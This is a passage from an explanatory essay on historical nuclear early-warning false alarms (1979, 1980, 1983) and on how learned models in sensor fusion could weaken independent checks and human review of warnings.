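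All the screens depended on one source. The U.S. Space Force says that NORAD had scheduled a software test that simulated a world war and was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. The simulated data somehow reached the live system. In *False Alarm*, a Department of Defense memo to President Jimmy Carter, the defence secretary explained that the system then automatically sent the warning to the other command centres, as designed. Agreement among several command posts was therefore no stronger evidence of an attack than a warning at one. The data also lacked the inconsistencies that might have revealed a random fault, because it was designed to resemble a real attack.

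Officers found the error by bypassing the computer and checking the raw satellite data and the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright notes that tensions with the Soviet Union were low at the time, so there was some scepticism from the beginning. The computer did not take those low tensions into account.

The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from when the data first appeared to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Eight minutes was reasonable for checking a report of missiles from the Soviet Union, but too long for missiles launched from submarines near the coast.

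Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the investigators were less certain because they could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Moving the tests off the live computers prevented false data from getting through this way again, even though nobody had established exactly how it had happened.

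### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

The next set of false alarms came from a fault in the equipment that sent out the warnings. NORAD constantly transmitted a filler message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

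At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data was ambiguous.

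Hart and Goldwater list three reasons duty officers concluded within minutes that the data was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected in an attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The satellites and the newest coastal radar also sent their data directly to each post. SAC could therefore compare NORAD's message with evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

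Another clue was that every count Brown's memo gives for SAC's display, on 3 June and two other days, was 2, 200, 2,000 or 2,020. Only 8 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers consist entirely of 2s and 0s. Someone who knew about the filler message and saw several such counts might have suspected that they came from it, but the display software treated all numbers alike.

NORAD's own display received its data by a different route and stayed clear throughout. This helped show that there was no attack, but it also meant that NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

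The procedure for ending the alarm then set off another precaution. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also required commanders to protect their forces, so Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. A correct verdict also did not stop the response at Kenwood High School.

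Engineers added software to block the error, and NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the error returned, the new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. These differences protected against the faulty chip, but according to the Department of Defense memo, the backup would send the same information to all the command posts. If the backup failed, the officers might therefore lose one of their three clues, the disagreement between posts.

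NORAD later added checks that the outgoing message matched the incoming data, and a display showing what it was sending. It also changed the filler message used in line tests so that it no longer resembled a warning, and a random fault could no longer turn it into a false report of an attack. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data under most conditions before alerting the crews.

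Hart and Goldwater were less confident about what would happen if a real attack followed stray data. They saw "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the alarm was false, and asked whether people searching for a fault could still respond properly. The repairs did not end the false events, which had not stopped by 1985, according to the summary of GAO's congressional testimony that year, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

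### September 1983: five reports from one satellite

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, when the system reported five missiles launched from the United States. According to the National Park Service, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov therefore lacked the reassurance of low tension that US officers had in 1979.

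The cause was sunlight reflected from cloud tops, which the satellite Cosmos 1382 registered as missile launches, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. All five reports came from the same error in that one satellite, so they were not five independent pieces of evidence. The system had already alerted the general staff automatically, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Petrov had only a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them that the alarm was false.

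He later said that his main reason was the number of missiles, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellite system. Accounts also mention that ground radars showed nothing. This confirmed his judgement afterwards, but it can have carried little weight when he decided, because missiles from the United States would not have risen above the radars' horizon until some minutes later.

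Petrov's reasoning can still be strong evidence. Suppose that 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, whereas nearly all false alarms would show only a few. A report of five missiles then reduces the odds of a real attack to about a hundredth of what they would be if the report gave no number. But the 1% comes from beliefs about strategy rather than measurement, and it could be wrong. For example, an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts. US officers had better evidence in 1979 and 1980 because they could check a second kind of sensor, which should already have detected at least some of the missiles in any real attack.

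Soviet engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections, much as Google's team did with thunderstorms.

### What a learned model could improve

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) sets out the case for using AI in early warning. Satellites, radars and other intelligence sources may produce more data than analysts can process in a crisis. A learned model could combine the data faster, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, and recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude.

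Combining sensors could also improve tracking. A weak radar echo might mean little alone, but it becomes useful if a satellite has detected a launch that would put a missile in that place at that time. If software completes this analysis three minutes sooner, officers have that much longer to question the result.

Of the three historical alarms, such a model would have been most likely to prevent the one in 1983. Trained on enough examples of sunlight on clouds, it might have rejected the reports before Petrov saw them. It would have made no difference in June 1980, because the error arose in the outgoing message, after the analysis. In November 1979 it could have made the alarm more convincing, because a model trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified the test data as a clear example of one.

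Models would have to learn from simulated attacks because no country has launched a large nuclear missile attack on another. Satellites and radars have recorded many missile tests and space launches, which can teach a model what a single missile looks like. But developers have to imagine what hundreds of missiles at once would look like, with decoys, damaged sensors and an enemy trying to hide the attack.

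Tests on simulated attacks have the same limit. If a model detects all of 10,000 simulated attacks, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.03% of attacks like those. Suppose a real attack has a 5% chance of differing in an important way that the simulator leaves out, and the model would then miss it half the time. The true miss rate would be at least 2.5%, more than 80 times as high as 0.03%. Two separately built models trained on the same simulator could both miss such an attack.

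### One score from two kinds of sensor

A single model that combines satellite and radar data can also weaken the two-sensor rule without anyone deciding to abandon it. The rule requires each kind of sensor to show an attack, but the model gives one score, so very strong satellite evidence can make up for missing radar evidence.

Suppose the model raises an alarm when the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by at least a million. The satellite data looks exactly like a mass launch and multiplies the odds by 100 million. The radars should be able to detect the missiles by now but show nothing, and the model divides the odds by only ten because its training data included many radar failures. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 10 million, so the model raises the alarm. The two-sensor rule would have prevented the system from confirming the attack because the radars showed nothing.

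The multiplication is correct, but the figure of 100 million is not credible. It would mean that satellite data like this appears by mistake in at most one ten-minute window in 100 million, or no more than about once in 1,900 years. Nobody has enough experience to support that claim, and the United States and the Soviet Union had several false alarms from different causes within four years.

Intelligence reports add another kind of dependence. If signs of unusual activity at missile bases multiply the odds of an attack by 100, the sensors have to provide only a hundredth of the evidence they normally would. This is reasonable if the intelligence is reliable, but it makes false alarms more likely in a crisis, when leaders are also more likely to believe them. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980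 could have been more dangerous at a time of serious tension. An officer who has read the same intelligence might also count it twice by treating it as independent support for the model's score.

Some intelligence now comes from predictive software. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that a product from the US company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, so more than one in five were wrong. That error rate covers all its predictions and doesn't show how well it would predict a missile launch, but a fused model that used such predictions would have to allow for their errors.

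### Keeping the evidence separate

Designers could keep much of the benefit of learned models by training a separate one for each kind of sensor. One model would classify only the satellite data and the other only the radar data, and the system would confirm an attack only if both detected one. In the army vehicle tests, this kind of separation left the classifiers' misses almost uncorrelated. Separate teams should also build the simulators.

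A fused model could still run alongside the separate ones. It could track missiles after both separate models had detected an attack, or flag data that looked like a known fault. But the rule would not let its score replace a missing detection from either sensor. Like any rule that requires agreement, this one raises the chance of missing a real attack.

Designers also have to decide whether to use satellite detections to direct the radar model's search. This saves time and helps find faint objects. But if a satellite detection also lowers the echo strength the radar model requires, a false satellite detection is more likely to produce a false radar detection.

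People need to be able to check the evidence without relying on the models. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that when sensors detected a launch, NORAD's command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world. Such a call is valuable if the people at the site can examine the original data rather than only read out a verdict from the same software. Staff would also need regular practice with raw data, because an officer who has worked only with finished scores may not recognize data from a faulty sensor.

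The US system already prevents one simple kind of double counting. According to Hayes, it sends sensor messages over more than one communications path, in case one fails, and software deletes the duplicates. Designers could also help prevent double counting of conclusions by labelling each item on a screen with the sensors and software that produced it. In November 1979, such labels would have shown that several command posts were displaying the output of one computer.

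Engineers could test the system by replaying a quiet day's sensor recordings, with simulated attack data substituted only for the satellite data. If the system confirms an attack while the radar data shows none, it no longer follows the two-sensor rule. The test should run on separate equipment because in 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's live warning system and caused a false alarm.

### Control of a launch and control of a warning

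Public commitments about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to use the weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia doesn't seem to have made a comparable public commitment. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would support human decisions but remain under human authority.

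A president who orders a launch because of a false alarm still has full control of the weapons, so human control of a launch does not ensure that a person has checked the warning. In the three historical cases, people intervened much earlier, when they decided whether the warning was true. The word "informing" in the US commitment might cover that stage, but it does not specify whether someone must examine the sensor data or may just pass on a model's conclusion. The agreement between Biden and Xi does not mention warnings.

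US officials relied on human judgment long before learned models were available. In a 1980 memo that Time describes, Brown told Carter that automated parts of the warning system would sometimes mislead, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer information. Sagan considered such confidence excessive. Bruce Blair, another critic, argued that plans to launch missiles before an enemy attack had landed weakened earlier safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was really happening. A person with only a few minutes to decide may control the launch but have no time to check the warning.

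The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, likewise argues that human control means little if decision-makers rely on AI assessments, or if AI leaves them so little time to decide that they need AI to keep up. Automation bias would make the problem worse. The organisation wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct regular, independent "fail-safe reviews" that take AI into account. These reviews examine how an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use.

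Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that both assumptions may fail for AI. Reviewers of a warning system could trace each piece of evidence from the sensor to the officer's screen and list every component that two supposedly independent sources share. They could also measure how much time a person has to check the warning before someone must decide whether to launch.

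Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, has announced plans for AI that would combine information from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and look for connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could help analysts without replacing the two-sensor rule if officers can still see what each kind of sensor detected on its own.

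Much of the information needed to judge that is secret. Strategic Command released its 2011 instruction in 2018 with parts blacked out, including the ten measures it uses to evaluate warnings of short-range missiles. Hayes cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. The US government doesn't seem to have published how often each kind of sensor raises false alarms now, how often their errors coincide, or whether a learned model already contributes to warnings of an attack on North America. Even less is public about the Russian and Chinese systems. Hayes argues that nuclear states should at least share their warning procedures with one another. That would show which checks each country makes before it treats a warning as real, though not whether its sensors' errors are independent.
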